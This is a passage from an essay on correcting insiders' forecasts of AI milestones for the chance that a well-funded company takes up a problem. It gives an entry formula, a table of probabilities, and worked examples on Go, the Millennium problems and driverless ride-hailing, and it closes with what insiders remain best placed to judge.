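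The six questions below, with a short formula, are a simple model of that kind for the date of an AI milestone.

### 1. What budget did the forecaster assume?

Most insiders give a date without stating a budget, so it helps to check the original interview or paper, especially for their reasons. More money would affect the forecast of an insider who says "we lack the computers" differently from that of one who says "we lack a theory". The best method is to ask what date the forecaster would give with a hundred times the budget. If that isn't possible, Armstrong and colleagues propose a check for forecasts in general, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and see whether the forecast still holds. In this case, one can imagine that a rich company had started on the problem a year ago. A date based on how fast one programmer improves a program would no longer hold.

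Sometimes the same people's other answers reveal the budget. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected yearly private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. That is growth of only 12% a year, and it came from the people who were dating a Millennium problem in the same few months. (The figures leave out much of what companies spend internally.)

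The usual mistake is to accept a budget that someone supplies after the event. People unconsciously edit their memories of their own predictions, so Armstrong and colleagues advise using only what the forecaster wrote at the time.

### 2. Is a well-funded entrant likely?

A company's purchases, hiring and publications give some warning that it may work on a problem, and so do a public score and free data for that problem. The problem's fame can matter more than its commercial value. OpenAI started on the Millennium problems after a rumour about a competitor, and said it published to inform the world about the pace of AI progress.

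The chance that at least one company takes up a problem is higher than the chance that any particular company does. If three companies each have a 15% chance and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 39%. In practice the figure is somewhat lower, because rivals watch each other and tend to take up a problem at the same time or not at all.

The other number needed is a rough ratio of what the entrant would spend on this one problem, not its whole budget, to what the field spends. Forecasters also go wrong by assuming that a company will work on any problem close to its business, which the drug companies did not do with protein structure.

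### 3. Has more compute helped before, and are answers cheap to check?

Contest records often show whether scores rose with compute. Testing one existing method shows only the minimum that spending could achieve, as the Go programmers and the Rosetta researchers found.

Armstrong and colleagues separate problems of grind, which yield to enough work and resources, from problems of insight, which need an unexpected idea. Only the first kind is fairly predictable. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with Claude proved 12 years later. The distinction is still useful, but some problems of insight become problems of grind if a system can produce thousands of ideas and easily discard the bad ones. How easily an answer can be checked therefore deserves more weight than an insider's opinion that the problem needs a new idea. But a score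 that is easy to compute is no help if, like the one hospitals used for IBM's Watson, it does not show whether the answers are good.

### 4. Is it a capability or a deployment milestone?

The exact wording of a question can change the forecast. In his interview with FRI, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says he began the question on driverless taxis by checking whether the organisation that defines the levels of driving automation tended to change its definitions, because a change could decide the result. For the Millennium question, AI's help counted as substantial only if five specialists would agree that its contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been made without AI. Panellists who expected the same events could give different probabilities because they read that rule differently.

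A larger budget does little to change the date of a deployment milestone, so an insider's forecast needs little or no correction for new entrants. Many milestones fall between capability and deployment. Running a driverless service in one suburb is mostly a test of capability, while reaching a given share of the country's taxi rides depends on factories, local rules and customers.

### 5. What does trend extrapolation give?

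The data must come from before the forecast, and the projected date depends on when they end. Go programs' handicap wins pointed to 2016 if the series ended in March 2012 and to 2018 if it ended in March 2014. For deployment, Mayland looked at how other technologies had spread, usually slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. An insider who gives a much later date than the trend should be able to name an obstacle that has already slowed progress or soon will.

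Mayland then does a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast has failed and looking for the most likely cause. He thought his taxi forecast might be too low if rules were loose and Elon Musk could turn existing Teslas into driverless taxis at once, or too high if an accident led to tighter rules. If most of the plausible failures are in one direction, the forecast should move in that direction.

Changes in insiders' opinions are also worth following. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* is by a writer who asks every mathematician they meet which Millennium problem will be solved next. Experts had once called Navier–Stokes centuries out of reach, but by 2026 mathematicians were naming it as the next.

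### 6. What does the entrant say, and what does it gain by saying so?

Mayland said his Millennium forecast depended most on how seriously to take Demis Hassabis. An entrant knows its own plans, but it may also want to attract investors, staff or customers. Armstrong and colleagues say that managers estimate the length of projects well when they are not directly involved in them. An entrant's date nearly always comes from someone who is directly involved. A forecast of a definite result by a deadline, such as Hassabis gave, deserves more weight than an expression of general confidence.

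When an executive makes a prediction outside their expertise, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury. If it then seems much less convincing, it was persuasive mainly because of who said it.

An entrant's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't reached a milestone. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce it until 27 January 2016, in a post by Silver and Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo*. Anyone forecasting that December when a program would first beat a professional was predicting something that had already happened.

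### The entry formula

The answers combine into one probability. If q is the chance that a well-funded entrant takes up the problem, then:

P = q × P(reached if an entrant comes) + (1 − q) × P(reached if not)

Suppose an insider gives a milestone a 10% chance within five years at present budgets, and there is a 40% chance that a new entrant takes on the problem. If the entrant would have a 50% chance of success, the overall chance, P, is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. If the entrant would have only a 15% chance, because results are slow to check or need approval, P is 12%.

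| Chance of entry (q) | Entrant succeeds 50% of the time | Entrant succeeds 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% |
| 40% | 26% | 12% |
| 60% | 34% | 13% |
| 80% | 42% | 14% |

Raising q by ten points adds four points to the answer in the first case and half a point in the second. It makes sense to settle questions 3 and 4 first, because there is no need to guess companies' plans if their money would hardly help.

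An entrant that needs two years to build a system must also enter in the first three of the five years. A 40% chance of entry over five years, spread evenly, is a 26% chance over three, which lowers the final answer from 26% to 21%. For an entrant already at work, q is the chance that its funding lasts until the deadline. General Motors' Cruise, for example, lost its funding before then.

The formula counts an entrant twice if the insider has already allowed for one. Suppose the insider's 10% forecast included a 10% chance of entry and a 50% chance of success after it. The entrant then accounts for five percentage points of the forecast, so the insider must put the chance of reaching the milestone without an entrant at about 5.6%. Using 5.6% in the formula gives 23% instead of 26%. An insider who assumed a 40% chance of entry and a 50% chance of success could not have forecast 10%, because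 an entrant alone would contribute 20%. Comparing these two chances with the insider's own is a quick way to find out which one the insider disagrees with.

### Three forecasts, with what people knew at the time

The inputs below are rough judgements based on what people could have known at the time. They illustrate the method, but other readers would choose different numbers.

| Milestone | Chance of entry | If an entrant comes | If not | Answer | Outcome |
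|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program beats a top professional within five years of 2014 | 30% | 60% | 29% | 38% | yes, 2016 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2030, asked in August 2025 | 95% | 40% | 20% | 39% | yes, 2026 |
| Driverless rides open to the public somewhere in the US by the end of 2022, asked in late 2017 | 100% | 50% | – | 50% | yes, 2020 |
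| 1% of US ride-hailing trips driverless by the end of 2022, asked in late 2017 | 100% | 10% | – | 10% | no |

#### Go in 2014

Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years", read as an even chance by 2024, gives 29% within five years. He named no budget. Google had just bought DeepMind, whose programs learned dozens of Atari games that year, but the market for Go software was tiny, so a 30% chance of entry seems generous. Go results are easy to check, but *Go-bot, go*, the print version of Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto's 2014 magazine article, reported that learning by self-play had not proved effective in programs meant to play any game. Self-play learning is close to the method that later worked, but a reader in 2014 would have had reason to lower the 60%.

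The trend, which pointed to 2018, made a bigger difference than the entrant. Schaeffer and colleagues also listed nine games, and programs had reached at least strong professional level in all but full-size Go. Replacing Coulom's 29% with 50% raises the estimate from 38% to 53%.

Hindsight most likely affects the 30% chance of a large company entering. DeepMind could have chosen any of dozens of games, and Angry Birds had attracted AI researchers for years without a large company taking it up. If the chance of entry is 10% instead, the answer is 32%. Hindsight also changes how the forecast under test is reported. In March 2016, *Human vs Machine*, in the French national research agency's CNRS News, put the expected date "another ten years or so" away for the AI world in general and did not include Coulom's "maybe".

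#### A Millennium problem in August 2025

The starting forecast here is the LEAP panel's 20%, since the mathematicians who spoke publicly gave no probabilities for the whole set of problems. Metaculus forecasters, in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), gave about 27% for a solution before 2030, although there were only 18 of them and their milestone was stricter, a published proof by an AI working alone. DeepMind had said it was already working on one of the problems, which justifies setting q, the probability of entry, at 95%. Some panellists had allowed for this, but that hardly matters, because with q so high the 20% contributes only one percentage point to the final estimate.

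The 40% is less bold than it looks for problems this hard, because there were six of them. If each had an independent 8% chance, the chance of at least one solution would be 39%. Proofs are also easy to check, and AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad.

The 95% forecast was based on DeepMind's work, but DeepMind's approach probably would not have solved the problem. In September 2025, mathematicians working with DeepMind reported signs of a breakdown in a simulated frictionless fluid spinning around an axis. The following February, according to Scientific American, three mathematicians proved that practically no breakdown with this symmetry would survive once friction was added. OpenAI solved the problem with a different approach, so a forecaster who relied on Hassabis would have been right partly for the wrong reason.

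#### Driverless ride-hailing in 2017

The money had already arrived, so q is 100% and the formula reduces to the entrants' chance of success. The roboticist Rodney Brooks already knew about the companies and their claims when he published his sceptical dates in January 2018, so raising his probabilities to allow for them would have counted them twice. Nobody was giving public rides without a driver, so there was no trend to extend. RAND's 2016 calculation showed how long a company would need to prove its cars safe, and General Motors had an obvious reason to give its investors an early date.

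The method gave a 50% chance of one service operating in a favourable place and a 10% chance of reaching 1% of the country's trips, because only the second required expansion. The first milestone was met, but two years after the deadline the share of trips was still 0.27%. Someone who believed the companies and gave both milestones 80% would have a worse average Brier score than the method, 0.34 against 0.13.

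That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a threshold of 1% is easy to choose when the real figure is known. A reader in 2017 could just as reasonably have been impressed by how many large companies had committed to dates as by the RAND calculation, which is easy to treat as decisive now.

The method scores 0.38 on Go and 0.37 on the Millennium problem. These scores are better than the unadjusted forecasts' 0.50 and 0.64, but worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. People remember both milestones because they came as a surprise, and even a good method will look too cautious on surprises. A fair test would use milestones chosen now and scored later.

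### What insiders remain best at

Even when an insider's date needs correcting, the rest of the insider's knowledge is still useful. Insiders are best placed to define the milestone. A computer can check every step of a proof in Lean, but Quanta Magazine points out that people still have to make sure the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant. The Navier–Stokes problem shows why the exact statement matters. The official version allows an outside force on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof needs one. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, because they assumed it made no difference. The proof solves the official version, but when it appeared nobody knew whether the method could work without the force. Only specialists could have noticed that gap in advance. Insiders also help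 choose better tests. Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt* describes a new version of FrontierMath made of real unsolved problems.

Insiders are also good at spotting results that fall short of what is claimed. Translation specialists did this when they tested Microsoft's claim on whole documents. Mathematicians correctly showed that the DeepMind team's breakdown would not carry over to Navier–Stokes, and Frank Merle, a leading specialist, agreed that the method did not work as it stood. Seven months later, a different method solved the problem. An insider's judgment that a particular approach will fail therefore deserves much more weight than a judgment that the milestone is far off, because the insider can examine the approach.

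Finally, insiders know what is left to do after a milestone, so they are the people to ask when a company announces one. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that the Riemann proof came without a version people can read. Levent Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why, and working that out may take years. Structural biologists could likewise say in 2020 that predicting the structures of protein complexes and RNA was still unsolved, and radiologists knew how much of their work did not involve reading images.
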